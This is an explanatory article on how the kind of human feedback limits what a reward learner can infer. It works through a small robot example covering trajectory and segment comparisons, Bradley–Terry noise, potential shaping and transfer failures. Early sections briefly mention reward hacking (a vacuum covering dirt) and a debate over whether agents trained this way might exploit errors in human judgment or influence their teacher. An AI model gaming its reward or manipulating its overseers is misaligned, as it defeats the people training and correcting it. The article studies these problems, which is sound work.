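# How the Type of Human Feedback Limits What a Reward Learner Can Infer: Trajectory Preferences, State Ratings and Other Queries

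## Rewards, trajectories and the questions a person can be asked

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent such as a robot or a game player learns through trial and error to earn the most reward. In the classical version, an engineer writes the reward beforehand as a formula. In reward learning, the engineer instead shows people samples of the agent's behaviour, collects their judgments and fits a formula to them. Reinforcement learning with a reward learned this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many people know RLHF from the training of language models, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also covers its use in robotics, games and simulated control.

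A person can give several kinds of judgment, such as watching two runs of a robot and picking the better one, or looking at a single situation and marking it good or bad. The kind of judgment limits what the program can infer, and some gaps in its knowledge will remain no matter how much more data of the same kind it gets.

### Why people supply the reward

Good reward formulas are hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The formula has to work on the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a vacuum cleaner that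 earns reward once its camera detects no dirt, so it can succeed by covering the dirt up.

Wirth and colleagues list three more difficulties. A reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these purposes can conflict. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, seem to require an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the engineer picks a large finite number instead. When several objectives compete, someone has to specify a trade-off between them that nobody may know explicitly.

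A person could in principle give the agent a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues consider this impractical for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the agent would have to wait for each reward, and that people find it hard to give numerical rewards consistently. The usual solution is to fit a reward model, a function that is now mostly a neural network, to a modest number of human answers. The model then estimates the reward at every step, including steps no person saw. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

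This doesn't eliminate the original problem. Kaufmann and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether an agent trained this way might learn to exploit errors in human judgment, or to influence its teacher to give feedback that is easier to satisfy.

### States, returns and values

All the definitions use one small example. A robot starts at S and should reach a goal G. It can cut through a flowerbed A, or follow a path through B and then C. It gets a reward for entering each square: −3 for A, −1 for B, −1 for C and +5 for G. It cannot return to a square it has left. It may also stay at S, which ends the run with a reward of 0.

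A *state* $s$ is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment, here the square the robot occupies. An *action* $a$ is what the agent does in a state. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is a whole run of states and actions from the start, such as S, A, G. A *segment* $\sigma$ is a continuous part of a trajectory, such as B, C, G, and can begin anywhere in it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "trajectory fragments" for what others call segments.

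The *reward* $R(s,a,s')$ is the number attached to one step, from state $s$ by action $a$ to the next state $s'$. Some authors let it depend only on $s$ and $a$. The *return* of a trajectory or segment with $n$ steps is the sum of its rewards:

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The robot example has no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$. The return is −3 + 5 = 2 for the flowerbed route, −1 − 1 + 5 = 3 for the path, and 0 for staying put.

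Return looks at what happened along a particular stretch. *Value* looks ahead: it is the return that an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy. A companion quantity, $Q$, fixes the next action and leaves everything after it to the policy. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G(\tau) \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

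$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the robot's policy is to toss a fair coin at S to choose between the two routes. The value of S is then 2.5, stepping onto the path has an advantage of +0.5, and stepping into the flowerbed has an advantage of −0.5. Under the best policy, which always takes the path, the value of S rises to 3, so the advantage of the same step into the flowerbed falls to −1.

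A square can also have a low reward but a high value. Entering A gives −3, the lowest reward of any step on the map. But a robot already in A collects 5 on its next step, so the value of A is 5, compared with −1 + 5 = 4 for B.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines the *regret* of a segment as the sum of its steps' advantages under the best policy, with the sign reversed. Regret measures how much return the decisions in the segment lose. The path has regret 0, the flowerbed route 1, and staying put 3.

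### What is judged, and how the person answers

A *query* is one question to a person. Its designer chooses how much behaviour to show, which can be an action, a state, a segment or a whole trajectory. The designer also chooses the form of the answer, which can be a verdict of good or bad, a score, or a choice between two options. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish these choices as granularity and arity, where arity is the number of items a person evaluates together.

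What a person judges and how they judge it are easy to confuse, because two familiar practices differ in both. In the most common RLHF query, a person compares two segments. In an older framework called TAMER, a trainer encourages or discourages the agent over specific states and actions. Listing the combinations for the robot shows how many others there are.

| What the person judges | Good or bad | A score | A choice between two |
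|---|---|---|---|
| An action | At S, is stepping into the flowerbed good? | How good is that step, from 1 to 10? | At S, is it better to step to A or to B? |
| A state | Is it good to be at A? | How good is it to be at A, from 1 to 10? | Is it better to be at A or at B? |
| A segment | Is the stretch S, B, C good? | How good is that stretch, from 1 to 10? | Is S, A or B, C the better stretch? |
| A whole trajectory | Is the flowerbed route good? | How good is that route, from 1 to 10? | Is the flowerbed route or the path better? |

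A pairwise trajectory preference is in the bottom right corner. A state rating is in the row for states, under either of the first two answer forms, because it can be a label or a number.

Query types lower in the table require less work from the person and more from the program. Wirth and colleagues consider trajectory preferences the least demanding for the expert, who can look at the outcome directly, whereas comparing actions or states well requires a sense of what will happen next. But with trajectory preferences, the program has to work out which of the many steps made one run better than the other, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem. Finer feedback makes this easier, but Kaufmann and colleagues say it is often impractical or tedious to give.

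Each form of answer has its own drawbacks. A person who rates one item at a time has nothing to compare it with and must keep the scale steady from memory. A comparison provides a reference point but leaves out how good the options are overall. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone choosing between two poor options can't add that both are bad. Likewise, a preference for the path over the flowerbed doesn't show whether either route is better than staying put. Scores of 7 for the path and 5 for the flowerbed imply a preference for the path, but the scores can't be recovered from the preference alone. Wirth and colleagues doubt, however, whether people can reliably convey the extra information in a finer answer.

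Some less familiar methods ask people to rate trajectories or segments of them. White and colleagues show a person one segment and ask for a class, for instance one of five from "very bad" to "very good". Their program estimates each segment's return and assigns each class a range of returns, setting the boundaries so that each range contains as many segments as the person put in that class. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also uses trajectory ratings, and fits a reward model so that the ranks of the predicted returns match the ratings. As the agent improves during training, the method merges the lower rating classes into a single "low quality" class and adds new ones for behaviour outside the old range.

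The opposite combination is a comparison between single states. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts these as well as comparisons between whole trajectories, on the grounds that one frame of a video game can be easier to judge than a full video. But asking which state is better can be ambiguous. Wirth and colleagues distinguish a short-term reading of state preferences, about immediate reward, from a long-term reading, about the return expected afterwards. Asked whether square A or B is better, a person could correctly pick B for its immediate reward (−1 against −3) or A for its expected return (5 against 4).

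Experimenters can also hold one choice fixed and vary the other. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulate both ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise comparisons on segments of up to 50 steps, so the span cannot explain a difference between those two kinds of feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) vary both choices in a mathematical analysis. They divide a run of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, and for each segment the learner receives either a noisy report of the total reward or a verdict of good or bad. The probability of a "good" verdict rises with the segment's total reward along an S-shaped curve.

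The number of segments, $m$, hardly affects how much reward the agent forgoes while learning from totals, but it matters a great deal with verdicts. The loss then contains the factor $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. If $H r_{\max}$ is 10, that factor is about 148 for a single verdict on the whole run and about 1.6 for ten verdicts on its parts. A further factor of $\sqrt{m}$ offsets some of this reduction. The best span therefore depends on the form of the answer, at least for answers that follow these formulas. The analysis doesn't account for how tiring or difficult a person would find each question.

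### Turning choices into numbers

The same S-shaped curve, the logistic function, underlies the standard treatment of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$ depends only on the difference between their returns:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)]\right)}$$

The formula applies to segments in the same way. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher return. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the error rate approaches zero. Knox and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing $\beta$, which is why many authors set it to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a person picks the path over the flowerbed 73% of the time, the flowerbed over staying put 88% of the time,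 and the path over staying put 95% of the time. Errors are most common when the returns are close.

To learn from such answers, the program replaces the true rewards in the formula with its reward model's estimates and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The usual measure of misfit for one answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A reward model that assigns 0 to every square gives each option in a comparison a 50% chance, so its misfit on the answer "path over flowerbed" is 0.69. If its estimates put the path's total ahead by 1, the misfit drops to 0.31, however they spread the totals over the squares.

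Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips are equally good or that they can't be compared. The researchers count a tie as half a vote for each clip and drop incomparable pairs from the data. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because attention can lapse even when one clip is far better. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

Some methods don't use a reward model. In *SP3O* (2026), a person still compares two segments, but the method uses these preferences to estimate the difference in the segments' returns and improves the policy directly from those estimates.

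The logistic curve can also be used if people compare something other than return. Knox and colleagues replace return with regret, reversing the sign because less regret is better. The two versions make identical predictions for the complete robot routes, because the regrets of 0 and 1 differ by as much as the returns of 3 and 2. The predictions match whenever both runs start in the same state, involve no chance and continue to the end. They can differ for segments from the middle of a run. The segment from A to G has a return of 5 and the segment from B to C has a return of −1, so the return version predicts that a person will almost always prefer the first. Both segments have a regret of 0, so the regret version predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either.

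## What comparisons of trajectories determine about a reward

Suppose people compare trajectories by their return, make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and answer as many comparisons as needed. A program could then learn the probability of every choice to any desired precision. It still might not know the reward, because different rewards can produce identical probabilities.

In the robot example, a flat reward of +1 for entering any square gives all three routes the same returns as the true rewards. The flowerbed route enters two squares and returns 2, the path enters three and returns 3, and staying put returns 0. No question about complete routes can therefore rule out the flat reward, even though it makes the flowerbed as good as the goal when the flowerbed is the worst square on the map under the true rewards.

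Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards remain consistent with unlimited data from each of several common kinds of feedback. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and assume the learner knows how people arrive at their answers.

### Grouping rewards by the answers they produce

Skalse and colleagues model a source of feedback as a function $f$ that turns a reward into data. For comparisons of full trajectories, $f(R)$ is the complete list of choice probabilities for people whose reward is $R$. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can distinguish the two rewards. So $f$ divides all possible rewards into groups whose members all have the same value of $f$, and unlimited data reveal only which group contains the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call this division the *invariance partition* of $f$.

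Some sources sort rewards more finely than others. A source $f$ is no more ambiguous than a source $g$ if, for every pair of rewards,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Each group of $f$ then lies inside a group of $g$, so whatever can't be learned from a source also can't be learned from anything calculated from it. Exact scores for full routes are no more ambiguous than comparisons of them, because anyone who has the scores can calculate the choice probabilities. The reverse doesn't hold, because adding 10 to all three of the robot's returns changes the scores but none of the probabilities.

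The same definition applies to the use of a learned reward, where $g$ now stands for what the engineer wants to calculate, such as the best policy. If every group of $f$ lies inside a group of $g$, all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same policy, so the program can pick any of them. An engineer can therefore tolerate a lot of ambiguity in the reward for some uses.

### Three ways to change a reward

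To describe the groups, Skalse and colleagues list the changes that turn one member of a group into another. The main one is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, and changes the reward of every step to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

States where a run has ended must have a potential of 0. Along a segment of $n$ steps, the potential of each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

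$$G'(\sigma) = G(\sigma) + \gamma^{n}\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

On a full trajectory the term for the final state disappears too, either because the run has ended or because discounting shrinks it to nothing. The return of the whole run changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever happened along the way. (Skalse and colleagues use endless runs and a discount factor below 1. The robot's runs all end, so the same sums work with no discounting.)

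The flat reward is a shaped version of the true one, with potentials of 4 for A and C, 2 for B, and 0 for S and G. Entering A then gives −3 + 4 = 1, and moving from A to the goal gives 5 − 4 = 1. The three steps on the path through B and C give −1 + 2 = 1, −1 + 4 − 2 = 1 and 5 − 4 = 1.

The second change is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This has the same effect as changing $\beta$, so a learner can detect it only when $\beta$ is known.

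The third is a *mask*, which changes the rewards of certain steps to any values and leaves the rest unchanged. Two sets of steps matter here. A step is impossible if the environment never allows it, such as a move from C straight to A. A step is unreachable if no run from the start can include it. If the robot could step from a shed onto C but no square led to the shed, that step would be possible but unreachable from S. A person could still watch a video of it if someone placed the robot in the shed.

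### Full trajectories from the start

Suppose first that a person could report the exact return of every full trajectory. Skalse and colleagues prove that these reports determine the reward up to a mask of unreachable steps and potential shaping with a potential of 0 on the start states.

The proof shows why no other changes can hide. Take two rewards that give every full run the same return, and pick any state $s$ that a run can reach. All the ways of continuing from $s$ can follow the same opening moves. Since the totals agree, the two rewards must differ by the same amount on every continuation. That amount depends only on $s$, and it is the potential:

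$$\Phi(s) = G(\text{rest of the run from } s) - G'(\text{rest of the run from } s)$$

The reward of a single step equals the return before the step minus the discounted return after it. Writing both rewards this way gives the shaping formula. The potential at A is 4 because the rest of the run from A is worth 5 under the true reward and 1 under the flat one.

Bradley–Terry comparisons of full trajectories leave slightly more of the reward undetermined. The potential on the start states can now be any number $k$, but it must be the same for all of them because people might compare runs with different starts. This lowers every return by $k$. With $k = -10$, the robot's returns become 12 for the flowerbed, 13 for the path and 10 for staying put, and every choice probability stays the same.

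So unlimited noisy comparisons reveal everything exact scores would, except one constant shared by all the returns. This is because the frequency of errors indicates the size of the difference in return. If people pick the path over the flowerbed 73% of the time, the path's return must be higher by 1. If they never made mistakes, their choices would reveal the order of the routes but not the differences in return.

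The ambiguity that both sources share can still be large. If the robot's reward depends only on which square it enters, there are four unknown numbers, $R_A$, $R_B$, $R_C$ and $R_G$. Comparing the three options establishes two facts about them:

$$R_A + R_G = 2, \qquad R_B + R_C + R_G = 3$$

Even unlimited comparisons of full routes don't show whether reaching the goal is good. The reward for the goal could be 5, 1 or −100, as long as the rewards for the other squares offset the change.

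### Segments of any length

Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of all possible segments, by contrast, determine the reward of every possible step. The rewards of impossible steps remain undetermined.

The proof needs just one kind of query. It compares a single step from $s$ with an empty segment, in which the agent is in $s$ and nothing happens. The empty segment has a return of 0. If people prefer the step with probability $p$, its reward is

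$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, people whose reward for entering the flowerbed is −3 would prefer that step to nothing 4.7% of the time, while people with the flat reward would prefer it 73% of the time. A program that asked this question enough times could rule out the flat reward.

Comparisons of segments determine more about the reward than comparisons of full routes, because segments can start and stop anywhere. Two full routes from S start at the same potential and end at a potential of 0, so shaping changes both returns equally and doesn't affect the comparison. The segment from S to A stops in the flowerbed, where the potential is 4, so shaping raises its return by 4. Shaping doesn't change the return of the empty segment, so it changes the difference between the two segments' returns.

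The result doesn't depend on showing someone an empty segment, which would be strange. In the robot example, segments of different lengths are enough. The segments S, A and S, A, G differ only in the last step, so comparing them shows that the step into the goal is worth 5. Comparing A, G with S, A then shows a difference of 8, so the step into the flowerbed is worth −3.

This requires people to treat a segment as the sum of its steps, even when they compare it with a longer version of itself. Skalse and colleagues also stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Getting the reward right requires distinguishing an answer of 4.7% from one of 10%, which takes many repetitions of the same question.

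### Segments of equal length

A designer may have good reasons to show two segments of the same length, since neither then has more time to collect reward. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on length to future work, but one consequence is easy to derive. If a constant $c$ is added to the reward of every step, each segment of $n$ steps gains

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1})$$

Both segments gain the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. The constant stays unknown however many such pairs people compare.

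Subtracting 2 from the robot's reward for entering each square changes the reward to −5 for A, −3 each for B and C, and +3 for the goal. The difference in return between any two equally long stretches of movement stays the same, but the complete routes differ in length, and the longer one loses more. The flowerbed route falls from 2 to −2 and the path from 3 to −3, while staying put remains at 0 because the robot enters no squares. This reverses the ranking of the three options, so staying put is now the best and the path is the worst.

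Comparisons of single steps leave only this constant undetermined, but comparisons of longer segments can leave more. The robot's map has only three two-step segments, S-A-G, S-B-C and B-C-G. Suppose the step from S to B gives −3, B to C gives +1 and C to G gives +3, with the flowerbed route unchanged. All three segments keep their true returns of 2, −2 and 4. But the full path S-B-C-G now returns 1, so a robot with this reward would choose the flowerbed route, which returns 2.

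An unknown constant added to the reward at each step is a problem when the agent's behaviour affects how long a run lasts. A constant that is too low favours finishing early, and one that is too high favours keeping going. If every run lasts the same number of steps, the constant is harmless because it changes every run's total reward by the same amount. It is also harmless in an environment with discounting where runs never end. Skalse and colleagues show that adding a constant there is a form of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state.

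A designer can also identify the constant by including the time after a run ends in the comparisons. Once the robot has stopped, each further step has a reward of 0 by definition. Comparing two of these steps with the two steps of the flowerbed route shows whether that route is worth 2 or −2.

The table shows which of the two wrong rewards fits each kind of data, assuming the learner knows $\beta$.

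| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open | Does the flat reward fit? | Does the reward lowered by 2 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at the start, and rewards of unreachable steps | Yes | No |
| Comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with any one potential at the start, and rewards of unreachable steps | Yes | No |
| Comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards of impossible steps | No | No |
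| Comparisons of single steps between squares | An added constant, and rewards of impossible steps | No | Yes |

Comparisons of full routes and comparisons of single steps leave different aspects of the reward undetermined. Comparing single steps determines the robot's rewards up to an added constant. The path has one more step than the flowerbed route, so comparing the two routes then determines the constant.

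### Using the reward where it was learned

The ambiguity of full-trajectory comparisons is mostly harmless in the environment where people gave their answers. Potential shaping lowers the value of a state and the $Q$ of every action in it by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages and the best actions stay the same. A robot that learned the flat reward would correctly take the path.

The ranking of suboptimal policies also stays the same. Since the potential is the same on all start states, the expected return of every policy shifts by the same $k$. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy. If an agent learns a suboptimal policy under the learned reward, that policy falls short of the best one by the same amount under the true reward.

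Masks of unreachable steps are also harmless, as long as the agent always starts from one of the usual start states. The comparisons don't determine what the agent should do if someone put it in the shed, but it never gets there from those start states.

Full-trajectory comparisons can therefore be the safer choice for this purpose, even though segments of varying length determine more of the reward. Equal-length segments don't give the same guarantee, because a robot trained on the reward lowered by 2 would stay in S even on the map where people answered the questions.

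### Using the reward somewhere else

Suppose that someone closes the goal, so that a run through the flowerbed ends at A and a run along the path ends at C. Under the true rewards, the flowerbed run is worth −3 and the path run −2, so the robot should stay at S. Under the flat reward, the path run is worth 2, the flowerbed run 1 and staying put 0, so the robot walks to C and gets a true reward of −2. If the path is closed as well, it walks into the flowerbed and gets a true reward of −3.

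The problem comes from the final state's potential in the shaping formula. On the old map, every completed route ended at the goal, where the potential is 0. The new runs end at A or C, where the potential is 4, so their returns include that 4.

A change in the discount factor can cause the same kind of failure. If the potential is 1000 for A and 0 elsewhere, entering the flowerbed gives 997 and leaving it for the goal gives −995, which still adds up to 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second reward counts slightly less, so the flowerbed route returns about 11.95 and the path about 2.91. The robot therefore picks the flowerbed, although the path would still be better under the true rewards with the same discounting.

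New steps are another risk. If someone builds a gate from C to A, the old comparisons contain no information about the reward for going through it, so the reward the program assigns comes from how its reward model generalises.

Potential shaping preserves the best policies under any transition dynamics, provided that the discount factor and terminal states stay the same. A learned reward therefore still identifies the best policies when the probabilities of outcomes change, as long as every transition possible in the new environment was already reachable in the old one.

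Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger negative result about transfer, but it applies to other kinds of feedback. It concerns a change they call *$S'$-redistribution*. This moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R'(s,a,s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s')\right]$$

Suppose the first step onto the path is slippery, and the robot lands on B 90% of the time but slides into A the other 10%. With the true rewards of −1 for landing on B and −3 for sliding into A, the expected reward is −1.2. Rewards of −2 and +6 give the same expected reward. $Q$ depends only on expected rewards, so it is the same in both cases, and a person who demonstrates the task by choosing actions according to $Q$ would behave identically.

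If the step later becomes more slippery and both outcomes are equally likely, the true expected reward is −2, but the alternative gives +2. Any other number is possible too. Call the rewards for the two outcomes $x$ and $y$, and choose a target $L$:

$$0.9x + 0.1y = -1.2, \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y = L$$

These equations have a solution for every $L$. The theorem generalises this by showing that, whenever the new probabilities differ from the old ones, for any expected value there is a reward that fits the old data and has that value. The result covers every source that the learner could calculate from $Q$, including the usual models of expert demonstrations.

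Comparisons of trajectories don't belong to this class, because the person sees which outcome occurred. Changing the rewards from −1 and −3 to −2 and +6 lowers the return of a run that stays on the path by 1 and raises the return of a run that slips by 9, so people would answer differently when comparing the two runs. Comparisons still have a narrower version of the problem. If an action can now lead to a state it never led to before, the reward for that outcome is undetermined, so the action's expected reward is too.

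The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute, and Skalse and colleagues note that this source of ambiguity disappears.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how bad transfer can be when a program learns a reward from demonstrations. It defines a distance between rewards, from 0 to 1, that reflects how differently they rank policies. If the probabilities of movement differ between the two environments, even in a single state, some rewards that fit the demonstrations are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other. A small change in the discount factor has the same effect, provided that actions make some difference to what happens. The discount factor result relies on potential shaping, the same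 mechanism as in the example with a potential of 1000, which involves comparisons of full routes.

The theorems describe worst cases. They show that some reward that fits the comparisons fails badly in the new environment, but not that a learning program is likely to choose it. Few programs would assign 997 to entering a flowerbed when smaller numbers fit equally well. But a preference for small numbers comes from the program, not from the people, and it would favor the flat reward over the true one because the flat reward has smaller numbers.

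### When the learner has the wrong model of people

Skalse and Abate also ask what happens when the learner, unlike in the results so far, doesn't know exactly how people answer. Let $g$ map a reward to the data people really produce, and let $f$ map it to the data the learner thinks they produce. The learner infers a reward $R_H$ that explains the data under $f$, so that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. They call $f$ robust to its mismatch with $g$ if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$ for the purpose at hand. They also require that $f$ can explain any data people might produce, and that the learner would succeed if $f$ were right.

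Their results again concern demonstrations. One standard model assumes that people choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its $Q$, at a rate set by $\beta$. A learner that uses this model can still find the best policies when the person doesn't follow it, as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. If the learner needs the correct ranking of all policies, the person may differ from the model only in the value of $\beta$. Both guarantees fail if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or how the environment works.

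A wrong $\beta$ is equally harmless in comparisons, since it only scales the rewards. Assuming the wrong form of noise is more serious. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, but the learner uses the plain Bradley–Terry formula. From comparisons of single steps with an empty segment, it would infer 2.82 for the goal instead of 5, −2.28 for the flowerbed instead of −3, and −0.89 for each path square instead of −1. Large rewards shrink much more than small ones because random answers matter most when the right choice is obvious.

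The robot would still choose the path, with an inferred return of 1.05 against 0.54 for the flowerbed. But if the path had four squares instead of two, its true return would be 1 and its inferred return would be −0.72, so the learner would rank it below staying put. Despite the guarantee that segments determine the reward, a slightly wrong noise model can therefore lead the learner to a precise estimate of the wrong reward.

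### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Most programs pick one reward that fits the data and then act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no indication of how wrong the result might be. They propose to keep the whole set of rewards that fit, which they write as $\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{F}}$, and to choose the decision $x$ with the smallest loss in the worst case:

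$$x \in \arg\min_{x'} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{F}}} \mathcal{L}(r, x')$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r,x')$ is the loss from decision $x'$ if $r$ is the true reward. The remaining worst-case loss measures how much the feedback leaves undetermined for that purpose. Skalse and colleagues' framework determines only whether the ambiguity matters at all.

The experiment simulates a three-lane road on which an agent may meet a ball, a square or a triangle. A simulated person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The program isn't given her values. It has to estimate how much more she likes a policy of always moving right than one of always moving left, using six pieces of feedback that include demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of policies. The correct answer is 0.39.

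Under the rewards that fit this feedback, the answer ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, has the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. The answer from an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes both negative and positive values, so the six pieces of feedback don't determine which policy Alice prefers. Computing the range shows this ambiguity, whereas a program that picked one reward would report only a single number.

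The method needs limits on the possible rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli restrict each one to between 0 and 1. Such limits can change what the robot with the closed goal does. Comparisons of full routes showed that $R_B + R_C = 3 - R_G$, so walking to C is worth $3 - R_G$ and staying at S is worth 0. If the engineer believes that $R_G$ lies between 0 and 5, walking is at most 2 worse than staying, and staying is at most 3 worse than walking. A robot that has to commit to one of them therefore walks, which is the wrong choice because $R_G$ is really 5. If the engineer allows values up to 10, walking could be 7 worse than staying, so the robot correctly stays.

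More feedback of the right kind would work better than choosing the limits more carefully. From the routes, we know that $R_A + R_G = 2$. If people also compare the step from A to G with the step from S to A, we learn that $R_G - R_A = 8$, so $R_G$ must be 5.

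## The order of preferences and their strength

A person who chooses the path rather than the flowerbed shows which route is better, which is *ordinal* information. *Cardinal* information would also show how much better it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a program can recover this from how often people mistakenly choose the worse route. If people choose the path 73.1% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the path's return is higher by $\log(0.731/0.269) = 1$. This calculation requires an accurate frequency, a known $\beta$ and the correct curve relating differences in return to choice probabilities.

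### Reading strength from mistakes

A single answer is not enough to estimate a frequency. If a person has chosen the path once, the program can always make that choice more probable by raising the path's return, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. With ten answers, the estimated difference is 0.85 if the person chose the path seven times and 2.20 if they chose it nine times. About 4% of the time, the person chooses it all ten times and the estimate is infinite again.

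Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* why reward models learn something about strength even though most datasets don't repeat questions. A neural network tends to give similar behaviour similar returns, so answers about similar pairs partly substitute for repeated answers about one pair. In their simulations, a standard Bradley–Terry model learned differences in return that correlated with the true ones. But they warn that this information about strength can be weak and noisy. It also doesn't extend across groups that no comparison links. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their answers don't show how a poem ranks against a program.

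A separate problem is that changing $\beta$ has the same effect as scaling the rewards. If $\beta$ is 2 and all the robot's rewards are half as large, people still choose the path 73.1% of the time. This is often harmless, since the difference in reward between the flowerbed and staying put is still twice the difference between the path and the flowerbed.

A program that combines answers from people with different error rates can misjudge how strong their preferences are. Suppose two people have the same rewards, but one answers with $\beta = 1$ and the other answers more carefully, with $\beta = 2$. If two paths differ in reward by 1, the careful person picks the better path 88% of the time. A program that assumes $\beta = 1$ for both people would infer that the careful person cares twice as much about the choice as the other does.

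The curve may also be wrong. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise don't reveal cardinal information. In an extreme case, a person might make mistakes on 26.9% of questions however large the difference, and the frequencies would then show only the order of the routes. A program could detect this error, because under the Bradley–Terry model the inferred differences have to add up. The path should beat staying put by 1 + 2 = 3, but this person's answers would give a difference of 1 for every pair.

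Other errors can't be detected from the comparisons at all. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a version of the model in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its utility $u$, instead of the exponential of its return:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{u(\tau_1)}{u(\tau_1) + u(\tau_2)}$$

Suppose the path has a utility of $e^3$ (about 20.1), the flowerbed $e^2$ (about 7.4) and staying put $e^0$, or 1. This formula then gives exactly the same choice frequencies as the usual one does with returns of 3, 2 and 0. A learner couldn't tell which set of numbers is right, even from unlimited comparisons of the three routes.

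### What people reveal when they make no mistakes

Without mistakes, answers carry only ordinal information, so they determine less about the reward than noisy ones that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Skalse and colleagues prove limits on how much information about the reward is lost when people compare segments of any length. Comparing single steps with each other reveals the order of their rewards, and comparing each step with an empty segment reveals whether its reward is positive, negative or zero. Any other reward function that fits the answers must give all possible steps the same order and signs. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number always produces a reward function that fits.

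Which other reward functions fit the answers depends on the environment. In one of their examples, the environment has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and $1 + \gamma$. Taking the second action once is as good as taking the first one twice. This tie is preserved only if both rewards are multiplied by the same number, so the answers determine the ratio between the two rewards.

No tie between segments on the robot's map fixes the goal's reward. If the other squares keep their rewards, any goal reward above 3 gives the same ranking of all segments. Noisy comparisons of the same segments would show that the goal's reward is 5.

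Comparisons of full trajectories reveal even less. Skalse and colleagues show that errorless answers always leave open every ambiguity that noisy ones do, as well as positive scaling of the reward. They don't claim that these are the only ambiguities, and the robot example has another. Returns of 100 for the path, 1 for the flowerbed and 0 for staying put give the same order as returns of 3, 2 and 0. Shaping and scaling can't turn one set into the other, because they preserve the ratios between differences in return.

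### Why order is not enough under chance

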